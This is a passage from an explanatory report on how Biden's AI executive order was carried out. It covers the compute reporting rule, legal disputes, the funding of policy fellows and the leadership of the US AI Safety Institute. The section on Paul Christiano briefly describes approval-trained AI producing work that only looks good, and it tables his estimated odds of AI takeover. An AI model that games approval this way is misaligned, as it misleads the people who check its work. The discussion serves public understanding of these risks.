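BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The proposal differed from Biden's text in several ways. BIS specified that sparsity did not count, which settled one of the uncertainties about clusters: a cluster would need the higher number of chips to reach the threshold. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second but no longer required the machines to be in a single data center. It left biology models to a separate survey. BIS also added a fourth category of information, on any other matter of safety, reliability or national security. It wrote that section 4.2 mandated this category, but Biden's text contains only the first three.

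Under the proposed rule, companies would also have had to report the results of "relevant" red-team tests, but the tests would not have had to follow NIST's guidance, though Biden had intended them to. NIST had until July 26, 2024, to produce that guidance, along with companion documents on generative AI for its risk management and secure software frameworks. It also had to start an initiative on measuring dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and help provide environments for testing models. Agencies reported completing every task due by that date on schedule, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). NIST and the institute did publish frameworks for managing risks from generative AI and dual-use foundation models. But under the BIS proposal, companies could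 have kept choosing their own tests, which would have made it hard for the government to compare results between developers.

Comments closed on October 11, 2024. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) questioned the use of computing thresholds. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it does not appear to have issued one or formally withdrawn the proposal since. The section 4.2 reporting system therefore seems never to have gone much beyond the January survey.

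### Whether any model crossed the threshold in time

An administration official said at a briefing that the threshold Biden's staff had chosen would miss current models but probably catch the next generation, according to a Time report that Morrison Foerster quoted. In September 2024, BIS still thought the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use."

No model released before the revocation is known to have crossed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first to do so. The GPT-3 figure in the table comes from Morrison Foerster, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates.

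| Model | Operations in training | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

These estimates are rough. When Epoch AI infers computation from a model's test scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at half the threshold might have reached it. Its data also leave out models that companies never disclosed.

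Grok-3's release date is misleading, because the duty to report applied to training and even to plans for training, and the model probably passed 10^26 operations while the order was in force. Before the release, Musk announced that the main phase of training was complete, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred that xAI had used about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, that many chips would need more than three months to go from 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If the estimate is roughly right, the run crossed the threshold in 2024.

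The cluster was also a borderline case. xAI brought the cluster, called Colossus, online around Labor Day in 2024, with more processors than any other AI cluster, according to Fortune (2024). Its 100,000 chips put it well above the order's threshold if sparsity counts. Under the rule that BIS proposed the following week, it would have fallen about 1 percent short, at least on 16-bit arithmetic. There is no public evidence that xAI reported the cluster or the training run, but such reports were confidential, so it may have done so. The January survey predated Colossus by months. The quarterly rule would have required xAI to report the training run, but BIS never put the rule into effect.

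If the rule had survived, BIS would soon have had to decide whether to raise the threshold. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by 2030.

### Does the Defense Production Act reach AI safety?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. One part lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers, and another lets it fund new production capacity. Biden relied on a third part, Title VII, which allows the president to demand information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. This includes information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

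Attorneys general from 20 states wrote to Raimondo in February 2024 that the reporting duty had no basis in this law, which they said allows the government to promote production but not to regulate a new technology. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, made a similar argument at a hearing the next month, saying that the country was not at war and that any emergency over AI would have no end date because AI was not going away (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). She also worried that a government list of AI clusters would become a target list for foreign hackers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that officials could surveil a whole industry for risks unrelated to production, according to The Washington Times (2024).

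Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, makes the case more fully. Mehra concedes that the act's wording on information is broad, and that Biden "plausibly" drew his authority from it. But the president may use the power only for the act's purposes, which in Mehra's view concern tangible needs such as vaccines, minerals and weapons. AI was not in short supply. Mehra cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear connection between an executive order and the purpose of the law behind it. Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress has delegated decisions of great economic or political importance unless it clearly said so.

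Part of this argument depends on a questionable reading of the order. Mehra says that the reporting duty was meant to deal with bias, labeling and other social harms, but the quoted passages come from the general statements in sections 1 and 2. The reporting provision's own stated purpose is to ensure the availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The major questions argument also looks weak if BIS was right about the burden. A few hundred hours of paperwork a year is trivial for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s, and BIS could not have used the answers to block a release under this rule.

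In its proposed rule, BIS answered the objection about supply by arguing that makers of military aircraft, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. Officials therefore had to know, it said, how many American companies could build such models and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use. An unreliable model could cause deadly accidents, and an adversary might disable or manipulate an insecure one. BIS also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defense industry could prepare for enemies who used them.

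The first part of this reply is convincing, because a survey of who can build an important technology, and how secure it is, resembles the industry studies that the act mentions. The argument is weaker for tests of whether a model can copy itself or help a terrorist make a biological weapon. BIS said that the results might show a need for investment in defenses, but catastrophic-risk experts wanted them mainly because the models themselves might be dangerous. A permanent system with open-ended questions is also harder to defend as an industry study than a single survey. At the March hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, defended the order in his opening statement as good policy but did not address the legal question. No court is known to have ruled on it.

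Biden's use of the Defense Production Act became relevant again when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appeared to threaten Anthropic with the act. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that Biden had only demanded information, whereas Hegseth probably had in mind the Title I power to compel companies. Biden's order makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, but it does not make every demand on an AI company lawful.

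## How risk researchers were hired into federal posts

Executive Order 14110 gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, but few agencies had enough staff who understood advanced AI. Agencies could borrow experts from universities and nonprofits, accept fellows whose salaries came from donors, make political or temporary appointments, or advertise ordinary federal jobs. Much of the later criticism targeted people who had first joined the White House before the order, and most of it concerned who paid them.

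### Borrowed employees

Under federal regulations, a university, a federally funded research center or an eligible nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency on an IPA assignment for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension (eCFR, *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, 2006). For-profit companies cannot lend employees this way. The expert must have held a career job with the lender for at least 90 days, and all sides must sign a written agreement before the work starts. A nonprofit must also convince a federal agency that one of its main functions is to provide research, advice, education or similar services to governments or universities.

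The agency and the researcher's employer negotiate who pays. According to the Office of Personnel Management's guide, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agency may cover all, some or none of the salary and benefits, and whichever side gains more from the arrangement should generally pay more. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal research office, has signed agreements with full, partial and no reimbursement. It gives the example of an academic on sabbatical, whose employer may not need to be reimbursed.

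Who paid for an official's post cannot be determined from the Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment alone. If the agency reimburses a university in full, taxpayers fund the post, even though the university still issues the paychecks. If the agency reimburses nothing, the lending institution pays, possibly with a donor's money.

Borrowed experts have to follow the main federal conflict-of-interest laws. They may not work on a government matter in which they, their immediate family or the organization they are connected with has a financial interest. They also may not take outside pay for their government work, except the salary that the lender pays under the agreement. OPM's guide mentions the lender's financial interests but not those of the lender's donors. A researcher on loan from a university center whose main donor owns part of an AI company therefore has no clear conflict under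 this rule, and much of the dispute over AI advisers is about whether the rule is strict enough.

The public learns little about these assignments. Each agreement records the expert's salary and how the parties split the cost, but it stays in the agency's files for as long as the agency chooses to keep it. Since 1997 agencies have not had to send copies to OPM. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that OPM did not know how often agencies used the program. GAO recommended collecting complete data, but OPM disagreed. At the agencies GAO examined, including NASA and the Energy Department, borrowed staff made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce in each year from 2016 to 2020. Those agencies checked candidates for conflicts of interest, but GAO noted that the National Science Foundation's inspector general had found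 in 2017 that the foundation needed better controls on conflicts among its borrowed staff.

### Fellowships with private funding

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in policy jobs, began as a project inside Open Philanthropy. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for its first class of 15 fellows, which also covered grants to some hosts and the program's running costs. Only three of the 15 went to executive agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Pentagon's policy office and the Department of Health and Human Services. Two went to the Senate and ten to think tanks and similar organizations.

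Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, explained the arrangement in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which he had helped launch, he saw people with technical knowledge struggle to get a first job in policy. He had no nonprofit yet, so Open Philanthropy hosted the fellowship while he ran it. Fellows trained part-time for about ten weeks and then talked to possible hosts, and Horizon paid them once both sides agreed on a match. In 2023 most of them earned $105,000 a year. Each fellow agreed on the work with the host, and it sometimes had little to do with AI. One fellow helped run the health department's free COVID test and mask program.

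Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, said that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows both in the executive branch and on Capitol Hill. The claim about Capitol Hill is doubtful, because the act's regulation covers executive agencies, courts and bodies such as the Library of Congress, but does not list senators' or representatives' offices or congressional committees. Fellows there probably work under different rules. Horizon's purpose also fits the act a little awkwardly. OPM tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs or use the program to help people change careers, whereas Zwetsloot described full-time public-service careers as the goal of the fellowship.

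It is harder to judge whether Horizon selected people for their beliefs about AI. Zwetsloot told Politico that it did not screen for belief in long-term risks. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but that it expected no particular worldview. Such an invitation attracts people who already worry about catastrophe, even without screening. Horizon's own page on the fellowship no longer had this language when Politico published its article.

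The fellowship continued after the Biden administration ended. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised places for 2027 at salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, and listed the Commerce and State departments among past hosts. Horizon still pays the fellows, and the hosts supervise them. Horizon has also added a program that places experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

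### Appointments and the talent surge

White House advisers often hold political appointments, which normally end when the president leaves. An agency can also take on a special government employee, a temporary official who may work up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. These posts are quicker to fill than permanent ones but offer little job security.

Biden's order added a recruitment campaign, the National AI Talent Surge. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reports that agencies hired more than 150 people between the order's signing and March 31, 2024, based on the agencies' own figures. Two federal technology programs brought in another 22. Agencies planned to hire more than 500 more people by September 2025 and said they needed over 350 beyond that.

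OPM let agencies hire computer scientists, data scientists and several other specialists without the usual ranking of all applicants, and agencies used this power in about 30 percent of their AI job announcements. OPM also allowed temporary appointments of up to four years for work on the order.

The figure of 150 is a poor measure of how many risk researchers entered government, because it could include very few catastrophic-risk experts. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force was recruiting data scientists, economists, product managers, civil rights lawyers and recruiters. Its main example of fast hiring was a group of 50 technologists for the Department of Homeland Security, who were to work on air travel, border security, child sexual exploitation and cyber threats. In a cover letter to Biden, the task force promised that new staff would help make powerful AI models safe for the public, but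 it did not say how many would do that work.

### From research centers to the White House and back

Jason Matheny is the clearest example of a catastrophic-risk expert in this group. In 2023 he recommended that Congress consider licensing advanced AI, and Politico called him a luminary of the effective altruism community. But a White House with no interest in AI catastrophe could easily have hired him to run technology policy, because he also had a conventional résumé. He had worked at Oxford and the World Bank and directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, before founding CSET, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Congress had appointed him to a national commission on AI in 2018.

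Matheny held senior titles at the National Security Council (NSC) and OSTP in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, before he moved to RAND. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence research, describes him as a "senior civil servant" in those years. The Washington Examiner has not reported that Matheny himself was on loan from Georgetown.

He did borrow Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, from Georgetown, according to documents the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. Open Philanthropy's money had built CSET, but it did not pay for Buchanan's work in the White House.

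Buchanan stayed for all four years, first at the NSC and then as special adviser on AI from June 2023. The newspaper does not report whether the Georgetown arrangement also covered the second post, though it could have if he did not exceed the four-year limit.

Buchanan, who now teaches at Johns Hopkins, is better described as a national security scholar than as a catastrophic-risk expert. CSET's *Ben Buchanan* lists work on hacking, defense against it, and the uses of AI for authoritarian governments. In Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025), he said there were military and intelligence uses of AI that he wanted America to have before China, "full stop." His concerns overlap with those of risk researchers because cyberattacks can cause mass harm, but someone whose main worry is losing control of AI would probably be less comfortable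 with a race.

Jeff Alstott followed a path similar to Matheny's, from the intelligence agencies to the NSC and OSTP and then to RAND, where he founded its center on technology and security policy. His testimony on pandemics and dangerous models places him among the catastrophic-risk experts. His influence on Congress was less public at first. In April 2023 he emailed a draft plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations, and told them that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had seen it. He asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson told Politico that the plan was not yet final. This was fairly ordinary lobbying, but the secrecy made the proposal harder to argue with.

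Tantum Collins is the hardest to classify. He worked at Google DeepMind for five years and was also a research fellow at CSET at some point, according to CSET's *Tantum Collins*. He then handled AI and national security at OSTP. By 2023 he had left and planned to spend the academic year at Harvard studying how machine learning could improve democratic government, which GovAI's *Tantum Collins* describes as his focus. He was back in government by February 2024, at the NSC.

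In October 2023 Collins gave a long interview to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with roots in effective altruism. The outline published in *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) opens with the risk that AI could lock in autocratic rule, which most people would consider a catastrophe. But his research was mainly about making democratic institutions work better, so calling him a catastrophic-risk expert stretches the term.

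Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow at CSET, has a more direct company tie for critics to cite than any of these four. He coordinated technology policy at the NSC, a senior White House post, and later became head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. His background was in defense and foreign policy. His move to Anthropic is not evidence that he favored the company while in office.

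### Open Philanthropy's grants

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures is their foundation. The amounts below come from Politico and Open Philanthropy's grant pages, except for the last row, which comes from Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
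| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch | Starting the center |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | Continuing support |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Biosecurity research |
| RAND | $10.5 million | By December 2023 | Policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research center and a research fund |
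| RAND | $2.5 million | After April 2023 | Policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | $6 million | After July 2024 | The center that Alstott founded |
| Fellowship that became Horizon's | $2.9 million | January 2022 | First class of fellows |
| Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 | Grant from Good Ventures |

If none of these grants overlap, they total about $146 million, two-thirds of it for CSET. CSET's first grant came two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so it can't have been meant to protect that investment. Matheny and Alstott had already left the White House when RAND received its grants, so the money did not pay either man's government salary, though it could have supported RAND's advice on the order.

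Open Philanthropy openly backed Matheny personally, citing his record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House when it gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at his discretion. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the center had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and a RAND spokesperson said that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its analysis. A donor that can choose to fund people whose views it already knows has little need to dictate findings.

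Horizon has become less dependent on its first funder. Grantable counts $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, of which Good Ventures gave 39 percent. The next two largest funders, National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation, together gave $14 million. Both manage giving accounts for individual donors, so it is hard to tell from their names where the money originated. Horizon's policy is to refuse donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it does so without knowing who the donors are.

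### The charge that donors were buying policy

Bordelon argued that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers across Washington while its main donor, Moskovitz, had interests in companies those advisers might help to regulate. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the $10.5 million gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the use of such fellows in Congress a conflict of interest.

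Critics also feared the money would crowd out other concerns. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Her allies were holding briefings on civil rights but had far less money.

Senator Ted Cruz raised these worries in a July 1, 2024 letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He pointed out that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days of the order but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. He asked who had done the work, and suggested that the answer "may be" people on IPA assignments. He requested the name, title, duties and written agreement of every such person at the department by July 15. He sent similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department.

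The arithmetic is weak evidence. Cruz's own letter listed other ways to meet the deadlines, such as giving existing employees more to do, and much of the order called for reports that career staff could write. His complaint about secrecy was better supported. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* noted that GAO had raised the same problem two years earlier, and that technology executives had previously helped fund dozens of science jobs under Biden. One of those executives was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose main interests were quite different from Open Philanthropy's.

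Cruz named two officials with close ties to leading AI companies: Collins, who had spent years at DeepMind, and Paul Christiano of the US AI Safety Institute, who had worked at OpenAI. But he did not show that either had come on an IPA assignment or that a company was still paying them. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, went further and described the program as a possible way to hire "Big Tech AI employees." The law does not allow an AI company to lend its employees, so any company money would have to pass through a nonprofit.

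The letter's more serious claim, which Cruz took from a March 2024 New York Post article, was that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the NSC, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department through the program. This is plausible for at least the two departments, since Politico had found current or former Horizon fellows at Defense and Horizon lists Commerce among its past hosts. But Horizon has other donors, and an agency may have reimbursed some or all of a fellow's salary. The signed agreements would show who paid each fellow, and no agency appears to have published a set of them.

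In April 2026, the Washington Examiner supplied records that weaken part of the charge. In the one case they document in detail, Buchanan's, the government paid. The newspaper argued that he had still pursued a policy Anthropic wanted, limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Its evidence for Anthropic's view is a letter the company sent to the Trump administration in 2025, after Buchanan had left office. The letter supports a policy that already existed, so it doesn't show that the company or its investor had asked for it, and wariness of China was common in both parties.

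It is also unclear whether the rules Open Philanthropy's grantees favored would have made its donor richer. Raji argued that only large companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden those companies and not smaller developers. Both effects are possible, and which was larger would depend on the details of the license. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners." Biden's order contained no licensing system, and its reporting requirement was too light to keep competitors out.

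Moskovitz told Politico that any profit from Anthropic would go to his philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. This answers the suspicion that he wanted to enrich himself. A smaller problem remains, because the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had taken leave from his professorship and "scrupulously complied" with all legal and ethics rules. No public record contradicts him. But those rules do not clearly cover a donor's investments, so complying with them may not answer Stretton's objection.

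He added that Biden and Trump had both used the act to hire AI experts. The program was in use during Trump's first term, which covers most of the period GAO studied. Alstott may be an example from the second. In April 2025, three months after Trump returned to office, SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, described him as running a technology forecasting program at the National Science Foundation while still at RAND. It did not specify whether he was on an IPA assignment.

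## Staff and leadership of the US AI Safety Institute

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute on November 1, 2023, at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. She told the academics and company executives in the audience that she would "almost certainly be calling on many of you" to take part (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*).

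### Why the institute went to NIST

The institute came from a separate presidential direction two days after Executive Order 14110, according to *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency*, a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The order does not name the institute, though Biden used it to create two other bodies, the AI Safety and Security Board and a White House council on AI. The Federal Register text assigns guidance on red-team tests to the commerce secretary, "acting through the Director" of NIST, without calling for a new office there.

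People almost immediately mistook the institute for a creation of Executive Order 14110. In *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, a December 2023 press release, the office of Representative Valerie Foushee wrote that Biden had established the institute in the order. Anyone who believed this would have expected the institute to disappear when Trump revoked the order.

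NIST was the obvious home for the institute because Biden had already given it the relevant work. Raimondo's stated reason was NIST's "long history of developing standards", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said the institute would draw on talent from both NIST and the wider AI community.

There were probably practical reasons too. Raimondo oversaw NIST and could open an office there without waiting for Congress. Companies also had less to fear from showing an unreleased model to an agency that could not punish them.

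The original plan for the institute covered more than catastrophic risk. Its main job was to evaluate the most advanced models, but the Commerce Department also wanted standards for authenticating AI-generated content and test environments where researchers could study "known impacts" as well as emerging risks. That work could have included researchers who study bias.

### The seven leaders

The institute had no director for its first three months. In February 2024 Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly to the post and made Elham Tabassi chief technology officer. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* still described the institute as one that "will be established". Raimondo added five more leaders on April 16.

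The table gives each leader's background and work. For the five April appointees, it lists the work the U.S. Department of Commerce expected them to do. There is much less public evidence of what each achieved. Kelly's record comes from Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

| Leader | Post | Background | Work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House adviser on economic policy | Oversaw the first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and cooperation with similar bodies abroad |
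| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Longtime NIST scientist | Lead the technical programs |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment researcher | Design and run tests of advanced models |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Director of an AI division at the University of Southern California | Shape the institute's strategy and explain it to outsiders |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Commerce Department manager and lawyer | Run operations and coordinate staff and decisions |
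| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford political scientist | Bring in the views of civil society groups |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House AI official | Align testing, guidance and standards with other countries |

Of the seven, only Christiano had built a career on catastrophic risk. Russell came closest among the others. An anthropologist by training, he had spent more than a decade managing research programs at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and at IARPA, which Jason Matheny once directed. He had also worked on forecasting, but his other subjects, such as trust and human-AI teamwork, are ordinary topics in defense research.

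Latonero's background was closer to the side of the AI debate concerned with social harms. He had a doctorate in the social impact of new technologies and had advised the United Nations human rights office. He had also worked on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and then on Biden's order, so he too moved from drafting policy to implementing it, a route that critics associated with catastrophic-risk experts.

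Reich was on "public service leave" from Stanford, where he co-directed a center on philanthropy and civil society. The leave could have been an IPA assignment, but the department did not say who was paying him. Campbell had the least background in AI of the five. In her previous job, she managed internal operations for 300 staff at the department's Economic Development Administration, including work on its COVID response.

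Counting leaders understates Christiano's importance, because he led the tests, which were the institute's main purpose. Neither the Commerce Department nor NIST appears to have published a staff list, so the share of technical staff with a background like his is unknown.

The institute's size is almost as hard to establish. A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that it had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute, but did not say how many people worked there. The figure of about 280 members in the same passage refers to the consortium of outside organizations, not to employees. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (February 2025) described employees as bracing for firings but gave no count either. There are therefore no reliable head counts over time to show how fast the institute grew or how much it later shrank.

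### Christiano's research

Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and in 2017 finished a doctorate at Berkeley in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn from data. He then worked on alignment at OpenAI. He was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied long-term risks, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him about how AI might threaten humanity's existence.

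At OpenAI he helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies now use to make chatbots helpful. In the usual version, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score *r*. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

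Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. If A scores two points higher, the predicted chance that people will choose it is about 88 percent. Finally, developers adjust the original model so that its answers earn high scores.

The reward model's weakness is that it learns what people approve of, which isn't always what is true or safe. This is often good enough when a person can check the answer. But a future system might write code or plan research that no person could fully check, and training it on approval could teach it to produce work that only looks good. Alignment researchers therefore want methods that would still work on systems more capable than the people judging them. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after he left OpenAI, does theoretical work on aligning future systems.

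Christiano's testing project, now part of METR, was useful because a developer about to release a product has an incentive not to look too hard for problems. But a private group can test only what a company agrees to show it. Christiano's federal job was in many ways the same work done for the government, which could not compel access either.

Christiano was less certain about the danger than his reputation suggests. In an online discussion in 2023, he wrote that it was unclear how hard alignment would be. One open question was whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones. He said he had little sympathy for people who were confident either that the risk was real and hard to fix or that it wasn't.

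### What he said about the odds of disaster

In 2023 Christiano published a set of probabilities, using "powerful AI" to mean AI that could make human labor obsolete. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the probabilities in full.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% that systems built by humans take over, and 7% that those systems do not but build smarter ones, which leads to a takeover later |
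| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, and 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from extinction without one, and 15% from other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

The three totals overlap, so adding them would count some disasters twice. They already account for future efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

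News coverage of Paul Christiano's appointment often reduced his views on AI risk to a 50 percent chance of doom. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that he "once predicted" a 50 percent chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity. The same article quotes his podcast remark that there would be a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level. That estimate was conditional on AI reaching that level, and he put the chance of a takeover in which many or most people die at 10 to 20 percent.

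The word "doom" can cover very different outcomes in his written estimates. The figure closest to 50 percent is the 46 percent chance of a permanently damaged future, and in more than half of those cases most people would still be alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. In the 2023 discussion, he also gave a chance of about 50 percent that AI systems built by humans would take over if nobody tried to stop them, compared with 15 percent in the table. The gap suggests that he thought preventive work could make a large difference, which is a reason to take a job testing models.

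Christiano called the numbers best guesses and said he might answer 33 percent one day and 66 percent another. This makes them poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, but they show how worried he was. Even quoted correctly, a one-in-five chance that most people will die is a highly unusual thing for a government official to believe about the technology he is testing.

### The House warning about research money

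The first public dispute about the institute's links to catastrophic-risk experts was over its plans to pay for outside research. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to Locascio about those plans. The six included the chairman, Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren of California.

The House members applauded NIST's work on AI but criticized the research it might fund. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from subject experts, and that researchers in the field did not agree on its scope and definitions. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the members also worried about invalid test methods and research done in corporate secrecy. They wanted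 NIST to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and they asked for a briefing.

The letter did not name the intended grant recipients. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one as RAND, citing two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a major technology company. The policy specialist might have had an interest in the matter, since large technology companies were likely to face the institute's tests. But a footnote in the letter supports the identification by citing a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

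The complaint about procedure has better support because a named official made it. Heather Vaughan, Lucas's spokesperson, said that NIST staff told the committee on November 2, the day after Raimondo's announcement, that they intended to fund two outside groups, without any apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11. Vaughan would not confirm or deny that RAND was one of the groups.

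If RAND was one of them, NIST would have been paying it to help carry out an order that RAND's staff had helped write. An agency can have good reasons for this, since the people who understand a new task well enough to write the order for it may be among the few who can do it. A competition would have let NIST show that RAND was the best choice.

A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process," had made no decisions, and maintained its scientific independence. The spokesperson would not say whether NIST staff had told the committee about RAND. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership. It is unclear whether NIST ever made either grant.

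The members wrote that developing good evaluations for successive generations of language models "could itself take years", a valid objection that the institute could not easily answer. Biden had given NIST 270 days for its guidance. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, took the letter as a sign that Congress was noticing how much political views could shape supposedly technical choices about what to measure. Politico's policy specialist said more bluntly that people who work on existential risk had no benchmarks. That was largely true, but it was also a reason to fund the development of benchmarks.

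### Opposition to Christiano inside NIST

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign if Christiano were appointed to the institute. They feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The appointment reportedly came directly from Raimondo, and one source said officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling staff.

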